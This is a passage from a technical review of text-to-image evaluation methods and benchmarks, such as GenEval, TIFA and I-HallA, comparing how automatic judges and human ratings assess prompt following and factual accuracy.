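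| Method | Ordering | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 69.3 | 90.3 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V as judge | 69.5 | 73.7 |
| DSG with GPT-4V as judge | 73.0 | 76.6 |

With other judges, DSG's ordering score ranged from 14.2 to 70.0. The question-based methods did better on errors that the researchers deliberately created by leaving something out of the prompt. On these errors, DSG with GPT-4V scored 82.6 for ordering, while CLIPScore scored 75.0. But using GPT-4V took roughly a million times as much computation as CLIPScore.

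This seems to contradict the large advantage that Hu and colleagues found for TIFA, probably because they pooled pictures from 160 prompts, whereas T2IScoreScore compares pictures made for the same prompt. If CLIPScore's typical values differ from prompt to prompt, it could do badly across prompts but reasonably well within a single prompt.

Results from Wiles and colleagues fit this explanation. Across their varied prompts, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.16 for CLIP and 0.47 for DSG. When choosing the better of two pictures for the same prompt, CLIP matched people's choices 54.4% of the time, DSG 49.6% and TIFA 41.7%. DSG and TIFA score each picture from a few right-or-wrong answers, so two pictures often tie, which probably puts these metrics at a disadvantage here.

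With a newer judge, Google's Gemini Flash, VQAScore matched people's choices 73.1% of the time, and the improved question-based method of Wiles and colleagues matched them 72.2% of the time. Both methods use probabilities, which makes ties less likely. The T2IScoreScore result therefore probably reflects the methods and judges of 2024 rather than a permanent limit of question answering.

### Testing generators and judges together

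FineGRAIN uses the same pictures to test image generators and the models that judge their output. Hayes and colleagues defined 27 types of failure, such as wrong counts, garbled text and impossible physics, and wrote 25 to 30 prompts to provoke each one. Five generators produced the pictures, and a person marked whether each picture contained the failure. These labels show how often a generator succeeds and how often a judge is right.

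The automatic verdict takes three steps. A language model writes a question using a template for the type of failure, a multimodal model answers it from the picture, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. If the prompt says "three dogs", the question is how many dogs there are. The multimodal model does not see the prompt. When the researchers showed it the prompt, it got worse at detecting some failures because it was more likely to confirm what the prompt said.

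VQAScore is vulnerable to this problem because its question contains the whole prompt. TIFA is partly vulnerable because some of its questions, such as "are there three dogs?", give away the expected number, while others, such as "how many dogs are in the photo?", do not.

On average, FineGRAIN's verdict matched the human label 67.4% of the time. VQAScore matched it 57.7% of the time when the researchers counted any score above 0.9 as a pass. Neither figure is high for a choice between two verdicts. VQAScore did best on colours, where it matched the human label 84% of the time, but it matched less than 30% of the time on both short and long text. FineGRAIN's verdict differed from the human label on more than half of the surreal pictures, where the right label is less clear. The judges often missed distorted bodies, and sometimes explained them as optical illusions.

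Hayes and colleagues report near-human performance in judging counting and long text, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. People marked all five generators as failing every prompt in both categories, so a judge that always reported a failure would have agreed with them every time.

### Training a model to judge

The judges described so far were general models that had not been trained to check generated pictures. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained two small judges for this task without human ratings. They collected 500,000 prompts written by real users and generated one picture for each, using 36 generators. They gave the strongest generators the most complex prompts so that their pictures would also contain errors.

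A large teacher model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote questions about each picture and scored every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 250,000 low-scoring examples and used them to fine-tune two smaller models, with about 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each learned to write the questions first and then answer them. The final score gives equal weight to whether the picture follows the prompt and to its visual quality.

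Marjit and colleagues compared the judges with older methods on seven sets of pictures that people had rated. The table shows each method's lowest and highest rank correlation. Soft-TIFA has results for only six of the sets.

| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| VQAScore | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Soft-TIFA with an 8-billion-parameter judge | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| DynEval, 4-billion-parameter version | 0.49 | 0.80 |

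Question-based methods now clearly outperform CLIPScore in this kind of comparison, although the comparison does not repeat T2IScoreScore's test of pictures made for the same prompt. Training also helps, but not on every set. Soft-TIFA beat the larger DynEval judge on two of the six sets they shared, by 0.63 to 0.55 and 0.60 to 0.59.

A judge trained this way may also learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher tends to count three monkeys as four, the smaller model is trained on those wrong counts, with no human labels to correct them. DynEval also matched the teacher less closely on crowded pictures. The overlap between their questions about visual quality was 0.89 out of 1 for pictures with up to five objects, and 0.70 for those with 16 to 20.

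### How reliable the human ratings are

Low agreement with people may be partly due to flaws in the human ratings. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had the same six trained people judge pictures in several ways, with 30 prompts for each skill. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

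| What people judged | Form of the question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Written text in the picture | Is the text right, yes or no? | 0.63 |
| | Rating scale | 0.81 |
| | Mark each word | 0.89 |
| Visual flaws, such as deformed hands | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.39 |
| | Paint over the flawed areas | 0.82 |
| Landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products | Yes, no or unsure | 0.47 |
| | Yes or no, with reference pictures | 0.57 |
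| | Similarity rating, with reference pictures | 0.64 |

The improvement for visual flaws is large enough to be convincing even with six people. It is less certain that marking each word works better than a rating scale, because the confidence intervals overlap. For landmarks and styles, much of the problem was that people didn't know what the subject should look like. They chose "unsure" 63% of the time without reference pictures and 2.5% of the time with them.

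The way people are asked to judge images can change which generator ranks last. On one of the prompt sets used by Wiles and colleagues, Google's Imagen had the lowest average when people used a rating scale, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest when they answered yes-or-no questions. A correlation of 0.5 with human ratings may be poor if people agree closely with one another and quite good if they don't.

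Eldesokey and colleagues kept yes-or-no questions for simple facts such as presence, number and position, without testing alternatives. They also had multimodal models do the same tasks. Agreement with people was moderate to strong for most of the skills that concern what the picture shows, but the models had trouble with counting and scenes with several objects. Qwen-3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, did about as well as ChatGPT-5.

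### Why these questions miss unrequested additions

Questions drawn from the prompt check only for requested elements, so Kasaei and Rohban's complaint about such tests applies to them, however good the judge is. A picture of four brown monkeys on a plain background gets the same answers about the monkeys, their colour and their number as one that adds a sunset, a parrot and a watermark. Any formula that uses only those answers must give both pictures the same score.

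The method's origin helps explain this gap. Hu and colleagues adapted TIFA from tests of text summaries, and they describe the prompt as a kind of summary of the picture. An accurate summary can leave things out, so those tests check only whether each of its claims appears in the full text. TIFA likewise checks the picture only for what the prompt mentions, so it doesn't penalize added details.

TIFA correlates highly with human ratings, but that comparison could not have revealed the problem either. Raters were told to score images by how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, so their ratings did not penalise added details.

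There are a few exceptions, all of which depend on the prompt setting a limit. A question such as "Is there exactly one cat in the image?" can catch a second cat. A prompt for a bridge with no cars can lead to a question that catches a car, provided the question writer handles the negation correctly. Exact text sets a limit too, because any extra word is an error. Eldesokey and colleagues therefore had people mark the gaps between words where unwanted text appeared, and calculated

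score = max(0, correct words − gaps with extra text) / words requested

If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" but reads "OPEN OPEN 24 HOURS", all three requested words are correct but one gap contains an extra word, so the score is 2/3. A request for a picture of monkeys doesn't limit what can appear in the background the way the requested wording limits what can appear on the sign.

VQAScore uses a single question about the whole prompt, but it can still miss added details that aren't in the prompt. If the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the picture also contains a parrot, "yes" is a reasonable answer because the picture does show four brown monkeys. Lim and colleagues take their questions from textbooks, which can catch an addition that makes a picture factually wrong, but not the parrot, because a parrot beside monkeys isn't a factual error.

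Finding such additions requires starting from the picture. A program could list everything visible and check whether the prompt states or implies each item. The scene graph of Qin and colleagues makes this possible for objects, but it might omit a sunset because their detector has trouble with landscapes. The program would also need a rule for what a prompt implies.

DynEval also builds a scene graph from the picture, but its questions about the graph cover visual quality, such as whether an object has a plausible shape and texture, and not whether the object was requested. An unrequested but well-drawn parrot would add several questions with favourable answers, so it could raise the score.

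## Benchmarks that test whether an image follows its prompt

A benchmark for prompt violations has a fixed set of prompts, a judge and a scoring rule. Keeping these fixed lets researchers compare generators on equal terms, but as generators improve, the prompts can become too easy and the judge can become less reliable.

### GenEval and its object detector

GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is one of the most widely used benchmarks of this kind. It has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of three apples", in six categories: single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts from two to four, positions, and pairs of objects with a colour for each.

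GenEval checks images with an object detector instead of question answering. As Kamath and colleagues explain, the detector, trained on a collection of labelled photographs called COCO, finds the objects in the picture and draws a box around each one. To check a colour, a program masks the background inside the box and has CLIP identify the object's colour. To check a position, the program compares the coordinates of two boxes.

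This method had weaknesses from the start. In a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, the two objects' bounding boxes overlap so much that the program would probably mark the position as wrong. The masking also works badly for objects with holes. Even so, GenEval's verdicts matched human judgments on 83% of the pictures in its original test, and on 91% of those on which the raters were unanimous.

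### How GenEval drifted from human judgement

To see whether this agreement had lasted, Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight generators released since 2022. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt, and the majority decided.

| Generator | GenEval score (%) | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
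| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores differ from human judgments by about three points or less for the oldest generators, but by 17.7 points for Gemini. That gap is much larger than the two or three points of improvement that papers using GenEval often report. GenEval also ranks Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people rank it first.

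Many current systems have a language model expand a short prompt before passing it to the image generator. With prompts expanded this way, the four newest generators all scored between 94.8% and 96.7% in human evaluation. GenEval's prompts had become too easy to reveal differences between these generators, and the judge's mistakes had hidden this.

Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap "benchmark drift" and attribute it to new generators, whose images look less like the photographs the detector was trained on. For example, dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table that didn't fit this pattern, the detector missed it. In another image, the detector labeled a toothbrush above a bus as a bird.

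Part of the gap would have appeared even if the detector had stayed as accurate as it was at first. Suppose it wrongly fails 17% of correct pictures and wrongly passes 17% of incorrect ones, which matches the 83% agreement in the original test. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a human score of 42.5%, the two kinds of mistake would nearly cancel out, leaving the GenEval score 2.6 points too high. For Gemini, with a human score of 93.1%, there are few incorrect pictures to wrongly pass, so the GenEval score would be 14.7 points too low. The measured differences were 2.4 and 17.7 points.

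The look of the images still affects how far GenEval's scores are off. Qwen-Image and Gemini have almost the same human score, but GenEval's score was 11.0 points too low for Qwen-Image and 17.7 points too low for Gemini, probably because the detector was worse at recognising what was in Gemini's images.

Replacing the detector with a multimodal model doesn't solve the problem permanently. Kamath and colleagues calculated VQAScore with three versions of Qwen's multimodal model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version was good at distinguishing images that matched the prompt from those that didn't when the images came from generators older than itself, but worse with newer generators. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA, which checks one requirement at a time, but the researchers warn that it could also drift over a longer period.

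### An audit of pictures that GenEval failed

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) gives more evidence of GenEval's mistakes. The paper's system, also called EPIC, checks a generated picture against a list of requirements taken from the prompt, then edits or redraws it until it passes or the system reaches a limit. GenEval's evaluator marked 227 of EPIC's pictures wrong, but when the researchers had GPT-5.5 review them, it judged that 190 (83.7%) met the requirements.

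| Category | Pictures GenEval failed | Judged correct by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 3 | 3 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colour | 41 | 29 |
| Two objects with colours | 90 | 75 |

If GPT-5.5 was right every time, EPIC's GenEval score should have been about 98% instead of 90.0%. But GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, and it reviewed only pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, so the audit doesn't measure how many wrong pictures passed. The 83.7% figure also isn't GenEval's general error rate, because when nearly all of a system's pictures are correct, most of the failures an imperfect evaluator reports will be false alarms.

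Researchers still use GenEval, though some now give it less weight. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) uses all 553 of GenEval's prompts and its object detection. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports GenEval scores "for reference only", and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) calls the benchmark a legacy diagnostic because its rankings can differ greatly from human preferences.

### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues released GenEval 2 in December 2025, with 800 new prompts. These come from templates, as the original prompts did, but contain more requirements. The vocabulary has 40 objects (half of them from outside COCO), 18 attributes such as colours and materials, six spatial relations, three actions (chasing, playing with and jumping over) and counts from two to seven. A program combines them largely at random, so the requests are odd but possible to draw.

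Each prompt has between three and ten requirements, with 100 prompts for each number of requirements. For example, "Two metal toys" has three, while "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten.

People checked pictures for half of the prompts, one requirement at a time. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best result for whole prompts, at 35.8%. The table shows how often the four newest generators in the study met each type of requirement when prompts were not rewritten.

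| Generator | Object (%) | Attribute (%) | Count (%) | Position (%) | Action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Bagel | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |

Generators almost always draw the right kinds of objects but often get their number or arrangement wrong. Many attribute errors happen when a prompt gives different objects different attributes and the generator mixes them up.

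Performance also drops sharply on long prompts. Gemini met 84.4% of individual requirements. If it met each requirement independently with that probability, it would fully satisfy 60% of prompts with three requirements and 18% of those with ten. It actually satisfied 58% and 4%. This doesn't prove that the requirements interfere with one another, because longer prompts probably contain a larger share of difficult requirements, such as those about position. Still, success on short prompts is a poor guide to success on long ones.

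Scores from GenEval 2's automatic judge, Qwen3-VL, mostly show the same strengths and weaknesses as human ratings. The exception is actions, where the four generators averaged 31.4% when scored by Qwen3-VL and 65.0% when scored by people. A low automatic score for actions may therefore result from errors in the scoring rather than in the images.

### Newer scores on GenEval 2

Mun and colleagues tested several newer open generators. They used the geometric version of Soft-TIFA to score whole prompts and the arithmetic version to score individual requirements.

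| Generator | Whole prompts | Individual requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 42.1 | 83.3 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 34.2 | 79.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (240 prompts only) | 31.3 | 77.3 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-4B | 25.1 | 73.1 |

FLUX.2-dev thus scores slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which received 44.6 from the same kind of judge in the original study. People would probably give all these generators lower scores for whole prompts than such judges do, as happened with all eight generators that Kamath and colleagues tested.

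Checking and correcting pictures raises scores much more than switching among these generators. EPIC raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B's score for whole prompts from 34.2 to 71.5, generating or editing an average of about 14 pictures per prompt. Most of the improvement was in counting, where the score rose from 57.6 to 85.0. The score for actions rose only from 37.6 to 41.6.

The improvement was much less clear on other prompts. Mun and colleagues asked people to compare EPIC's pictures with uncorrected ones from the same generator, using 200 prompts from an older collection, DrawBench. People preferred EPIC's pictures for following the prompt 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half, but the difference was not statistically significant. EPIC checks for the same kinds of requirement that GenEval 2 scores, so a large gain on GenEval 2 may be weak evidence of how well a system handles more natural requests.

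### InfiHall-Bench

Qiao and colleagues made InfiHall-Bench for visual autoregressive models such as Infinity, although it works with any image generator. It has 411 prompts that combine five skills:

- **Attribute binding.** Properties such as colour, material and texture belong to the right object. This skill appears in 302 prompts.
- **Spatial relation.** Objects are in the requested positions. This appears in 337 prompts.
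- **Action relation.** The right subject performs the requested action on the right object. This appears in all 411 prompts.
- **Part consistency.** A requested part, such as a basket on a bicycle, is present and correct. This appears in 210 prompts.
- **Scene consistency.** The elements together form the requested scene. This also appears in all 411 prompts.

One prompt asks for a man on a sidewalk carrying a folded chair behind a bicycle with a front basket. The smallest Infinity model drew the sidewalk, man, bicycle and basket, but the man seems to be pushing or riding the bicycle instead of carrying the chair. The picture contains most of the requested objects but not the requested action or layout.

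A language model wrote the prompts. It was instructed to make each one a single natural sentence, usually of 10 to 25 words, about familiar things that someone could check by looking at the picture, and to avoid counting, negation, comparison, written text and specialist knowledge.

A program then removed prompts that were malformed, ambiguous, subjective or too similar to others. The researchers adjusted the selection so that common combinations of skills wouldn't dominate. They also reviewed the prompts by hand and changed or removed those that had more than one reasonable interpretation or included a requested part that would normally be hidden.

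The final prompts test an average of 4.05 skills each, more than the two to four that the instructions specified. Either the language model exceeded the limit or someone added labels later.

The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores each skill and the whole prompt from 0 to 10, with short reasons. Its instructions are to rely only on what is visible and to lower the score when uncertain. The published averages appear to be multiplied by ten, so an overall score of 67 means about 6.7 out of 10, not that 67% of the images were correct.

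These are the scores of the generators before any fine-tuning on similar prompts:

| Generator | Overall | Scene | Attribute | Part | Action | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.08 | 92.87 | 90.35 | 75.70 | 66.85 | 54.13 |
| Infinity-8B | 65.77 | 96.08 | 88.94 | 76.55 | 64.53 | 56.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64.04 | 93.77 | 86.57 | 75.62 | 61.90 | 53.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 61.68 | 91.02 | 85.76 | 67.40 | 58.28 | 52.46 |
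| Infinity-8B-512 | 56.42 | 90.90 | 82.12 | 62.55 | 53.05 | 42.70 |
| PixArt-Σ | 51.76 | 85.44 | 76.36 | 54.43 | 45.74 | 39.94 |
| Infinity-2B | 50.83 | 87.64 | 77.77 | 54.81 | 48.40 | 39.02 |
| SDXL | 47.49 | 87.66 | 68.91 | 55.40 | 40.80 | 33.03 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 46.69 | 78.25 | 66.43 | 55.15 | 37.28 | 43.29 |
| LlamaGen | 34.26 | 64.57 | 45.80 | 33.45 | 32.38 | 23.26 |

Nearly every generator scores lowest on spatial relations, as do most of the newer generators in the human results on GenEval 2. Infinity-8B scores 96.08 on scenes but 56.56 on spatial relations.

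The high scene scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition. Under that definition, a scene is consistent only when its objects, properties and relations are all correct, so a picture with a wrong layout should also lose points for its scene. The instructions for writing prompts define a scene more simply, as a clear environment or location. The judge may have applied something closer to this simpler definition, in which case Infinity-8B's score of 96.08 mostly means that it draws the right setting.

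### Combining simple requirements or adding harder knowledge

Qiao and colleagues built a new benchmark partly because older ones didn't clearly distinguish between the Infinity models. T2I-CompBench (2023) tests attributes, relations and more complex combinations, with specialised models as judges. On its complex prompts, the three Infinity models scored between 0.513 and 0.524.

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenAI-Bench, which has 1,600 prompts and more than 15,000 human ratings and covers skills such as counting, comparison and negation. The Infinity models' overall scores range from 0.734 to 0.796 on GenAI-Bench and from 50.83 to 65.77 on InfiHall-Bench. The wider range on InfiHall-Bench is useful only if it reflects real differences between the models, but the order of the scores does match the models'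 size and resolution.

Requiring knowledge or reasoning can also make a benchmark harder. Qiao and colleagues avoided this to separate errors of interpretation from errors of drawing, and results from GenOlympiad support their choice. Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite GenOlympiad's very hard prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, which then met every hard requirement in 33.0% of tasks, up from 14.9% with the original prompts. Because the image generator was the same, many of the original failures must have depended on how the prompt presented the task.

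Stating requirements explicitly doesn't completely separate a model's ability to understand a prompt from its ability to draw it, though. GenEval 2's prompts need no special knowledge, but rewriting them raised FLUX.1-dev's human-rated score for whole prompts from 15.3% to 29.5%.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Qwen-Image-Bench* that the leading generators have largely mastered basic prompt following, and that benchmarks should concentrate on realism and creativity. GPT Image 2 came first among the 18 generators they compared, scoring 65.2 out of 100 on English prompts.

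*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports that current commercial generators usually satisfy requirements about single objects and pairs, but often fail on requirements about groups of objects. They succeeded in only 31% of checks when a prompt required two groups to have the same number of objects, and in 33% when it required one group to be a certain multiple of another's size. These requests involve no obscure knowledge, so testing harder knowledge isn't the only way to challenge a strong generator.

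InfiHall-Bench leaves out some of the simplest requirements that are hard to meet, such as counting and negation. Infinity-8B scored 0.491 on negation in GenAI-Bench, no better than the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, which scored 0.492.

### How far to trust InfiHall-Bench's scores

All the scores depend on one judge, and Qiao and colleagues don't report how well it agrees with people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They counted objects and parts in generated pictures, such as chairs and the leaflets of a clover, and then had several multimodal models count them under different instructions. Some instructions let the model reject a picture as too unclear to count.

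On 2,280 pictures, every combination of judge and instructions showed a smaller gap between FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512 than the human results did, by 7.5 to 25.0 percentage points. When the researchers added a third generator, Z-Image, all four combinations they tested ranked it and FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from the human results. A judge can also misjudge many individual pictures and still get the average right, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

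The researchers supplied the human counts themselves, and counting may be harder for judges than the skills in InfiHall-Bench. Still, FLUX.1-dev's lead of 1.31 points over Infinity-8B is too small to show which model is better. The difference of almost 20 points between FLUX.1-dev and SDXL is much more likely to be real.

The prompts may also be unfair to Infinity, because the language model was given the names of the three Infinity models and told to write prompts likely to make them fail. If this worked, Infinity would look worse than it should beside FLUX.1-dev. The effect may be small, because a language model probably has little information about Infinity's particular weaknesses, and the described filtering steps don't select prompts by whether Infinity failed them. A more practical limitation is that the comparison includes no leading generator from 2026, so it doesn't show whether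 the prompts are still difficult for the best models.

Like GenEval 2, InfiHall-Bench has no separate score for unrequested additions. Its five skills cover only what the prompt requests, though its judge might lower the overall score for a distracting extra object.

The sunset experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues shows that such a benchmark can miss a change in a model's images. Sunset light became more common in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the GenEval 2 score for whole prompts, which barely improved or fell, would not have revealed this. The researchers found it only because they had a second multimodal model check specifically for sunset light.

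Abdoli and colleagues counted missed requirements and active errors separately for four generators on 48 detailed prompts. Active errors include invented objects as well as faults such as garbled text. Nano Banana Pro, the best of the four, averaged 0.5 missed requirements and 0.8 active errors per prompt. All four generators had more active errors than missed requirements.

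## Benchmarks that test whether an image is factually right

An image can match every word of its prompt and still be factually wrong, and questions drawn from the prompt may not reveal the error. For the prompt "a molecule of methane", TIFA's questions would be whether the image shows a molecule and whether the object is a molecule or an atom. Lim and colleagues point out that an image with the wrong number of atoms can pass both.

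The same problem arises with comb-pattern pottery. Three of the five generators tested drew pots with a comb-like pattern, but the shapes and patterns differed from those of the historical pots, which are typically brown and conical with diagonal lines. Asking whether the pot has a comb pattern would not reveal these differences.

Lim, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *FAGER*, measured how often such errors mislead automatic scoring. They paired real pictures with DALL-E 3 pictures for the same science and history prompts. The DALL-E 3 pictures came from a collection of known errors, so a method that measured factual accuracy should rarely have scored them higher. VQAScore, which uses one question about the whole prompt, scored the generated picture higher in 63% of the science pairs and 47% of the history pairs. FineGRAIN did so in 44% and 28%, respectively.

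### How I-HallA works

That collection is I-HallA v1.0, which Lim, Choi and Shim published in 2024. It has 100 science prompts and 100 history prompts, and its construction took four steps:

1. Ten graduate students chose prompts from three science and two history textbooks. For each prompt they kept a factual picture, usually the textbook's own figure.
2. They generated ten pictures per prompt with each of five generators and agreed on the one with the most obvious factual error. This gave 200 factual and 1,000 generated pictures.
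3. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, judged whether the factual picture and DALL-E 3's picture were accurate and explained why. It did this five times for each picture. The researchers kept only explanations that came with a correct verdict, and the students revised them. Where GPT-4o never gave a correct verdict, the students wrote the explanation themselves.
4. GPT-4o used the explanations to write five multiple-choice questions for each prompt, 1,000 in all. Each has five options, the last of which is "None of the above". The students then revised the questions.

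To score a picture, GPT-4o answers its five questions. With P as the set of prompts, Q_p as the questions for prompt p, â as the judge's answer and g as the reference answer, the formula is

score = (1/|P|) · Σ_p (1/|Q_p|) · Σ_q 1[â_q = g_q]

DALL-E 3's picture of methane scored 0.2 because only one of the five questions about it was answered correctly. That answer was correct because the picture showed the outer atoms all equally far from the central one.

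### What the scores from 2024 mean

The table gives the ordinary score and a stricter one, which counts a picture only if all five answers are right.

| Pictures | Science | History | Science, all five right | History, all five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.353 | 0.535 | 0.033 | 0.110 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.533 | 0.030 | 0.117 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.336 | 0.540 | 0.027 | 0.120 |
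| SDXL | 0.398 | 0.579 | 0.077 | 0.110 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.661 | 0.666 | 0.227 | 0.133 |
| Factual pictures | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.517 | 0.533 |

These generators are now old, and their scores probably understate how good they were. Lim and colleagues say they evaluated the 200 factual and 1,000 hallucinated pictures, so each generator's score comes from pictures chosen for their errors. DALL-E 3's 0.661 is therefore closer to the score for the worst of ten attempts than to the score for a typical one. All five generators went through the same selection, so it distorts their ranking less than it distorts the gap between their scores and those of the factual pictures.

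The factual pictures should score close to 1, since the questions are about facts that these pictures show. Instead, the judge's answer disagreed with the reference on about one question in seven. If these disagreements were independent, the measured rates would lead all five answers to match the reference for about 46% of the science pictures and 51% of the history pictures. The actual figures are only slightly higher, at 51.7% and 53.3%. The faults therefore seem to be spread over roughly half the prompts, so removing a few prompts would not fix the benchmark.

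Each disagreement could come from a bad question, such as one about something the picture doesn't show, or from a mistake by the judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini, the factual pictures scored almost the same, 0.844 and 0.868. This hints that many of the disagreements come from bad questions, although two models from one company may also make the same mistakes.

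In either case, a perfect generator would score about 0.86 on average rather than 1, and would pass the strict test only about half the time. The five generators' strict history scores differ by at most 0.023, too little to rank them.

### A correlation of 0.95 from ten pictures

To check GPT-4o's scoring, the researchers asked 53 people to answer the same questions. The people's scores and GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.95, but across only ten pictures, one for each of ten prompts. Having 53 participants makes the average human score for each picture more precise, but with ten pictures the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation still runs from 0.80 to 0.99. Four of the pictures were factual and six had conspicuous errors, and such a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get.

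The participants also didn't see the prompts and weren't allowed to look up facts, so the study tested only whether GPT-4o interprets pictures as people do, not whether the pictures were factually accurate. If a reference answer was wrong, people and GPT-4o could both be marked wrong and still agree perfectly.

GPT-4o adds to this problem because it wrote the explanations, turned them into questions and then answered the questions. An error about a historical object could therefore enter the answer key and later be scored as correct. The students' revisions reduce this risk, but the students may have missed errors outside their own fields.

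The choice of judge also changes how the generators compare. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, DALL-E 3's science score fell to 0.454, the same as SDXL's, so its lead of 26 points disappeared. With GPT-4-turbo, SDXL scored higher than DALL-E 3 in history, 0.670 to 0.626.

### T2I-FactualBench and reference pictures

People recognise some things, such as a Basset hound, by their overall appearance, which five multiple-choice questions capture badly. *T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the judge a reference picture. Its 3,000 prompts cover 1,600 specific concepts, such as dog breeds, dishes and landmarks, each with fewer than four subtypes in the knowledge base BabelNet. The prompts have three levels: a concept alone, a concept in a particular action, state or setting, and several concepts together.

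GPT-4o compares each generated concept with the reference and gives a separate score of 0 or 1 for its shape, colour, texture and distinctive details. The concept's score is the average of the four. A separate question checks whether the picture shows the requested action, state or setting.

The rank correlation between these concept scores and human ratings was 0.57, compared with 0.44 without the reference picture and 0.35 for TIFA. The 0.57 is far below I-HallA's 0.95, but it is more informative because the validation set had 900 samples.

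The researchers also tried giving the generators the missing knowledge, as reference pictures or as written descriptions. The table shows results for single concepts.

| Generator | Concept alone | Requested action, state or setting shown |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 45.8 | 65.8 |
| MS-Diffusion (SDXL with reference pictures) | 84.8 | 50.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 35.6 | 58.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev with descriptions | 41.2 | 59.8 |
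| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 46.2 | 71.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with descriptions | 49.7 | 65.8 |
| DALL-E 3 (without prompts about people) | 55.5 | 88.5 |

Reference pictures greatly improved the subject's appearance, while written descriptions helped much less. But the pictures also made the generator worse at showing the subject as requested. Some of the improvement in appearance may come from copying the pictures, which a judge that compares appearances would reward.

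Another test suggests that unfamiliar subjects were a large part of the problem. In 100 of the prompts that combine concepts, the researchers replaced specific names with general ones, such as "Basset hound dog" with "dog". Stable Diffusion 3.5's concept score rose from 65.0 to 85.3, and FLUX.1-dev's from 55.3 to 84.3.

### Facts that the generator has to work out

Prompts may also describe a subject without naming it. *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes 200 such prompts. For example, a prompt for the first mammal cloned from an adult cell should produce Dolly the sheep. Another 200 require scientific reasoning, such as "a trampoline with an iron ball on it", where the ball should stretch the surface downwards. The other 400 cover idioms and graphic design, which have less to do with factual accuracy.

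A language model receives the intended meaning of each prompt and writes questions with scoring criteria, which a multimodal model uses to score the picture. For these two categories, 70% of the accuracy score depends on what the generator had to infer and 30% on details stated in the prompt. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to describe the intended picture explicitly.

| Generator | Unnamed subjects | After rewriting | Science | After rewriting |
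|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 77.5 | 83.4 | 74.7 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 66.7 | 72.1 |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.1 | 76.9 | 53.2 | 67.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 46.6 | 77.7 | 52.9 | 68.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 45.1 | 72.0 | 46.7 | 69.1 |

When prompts did not name their subject, rewriting them reduced GPT-Image-1's lead over Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 30.9 points to 5.7. Most of that lead therefore came from working out what to draw rather than drawing it better.

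Stating the facts in a prompt doesn't always correct the image. Lim and colleagues repeatedly rewrote a prompt for a water molecule until it specified two hydrogen atoms, one oxygen atom and an angle of about 104.5 degrees, but DALL-E 3 still drew the molecule incorrectly. This is a single example from an older generator.

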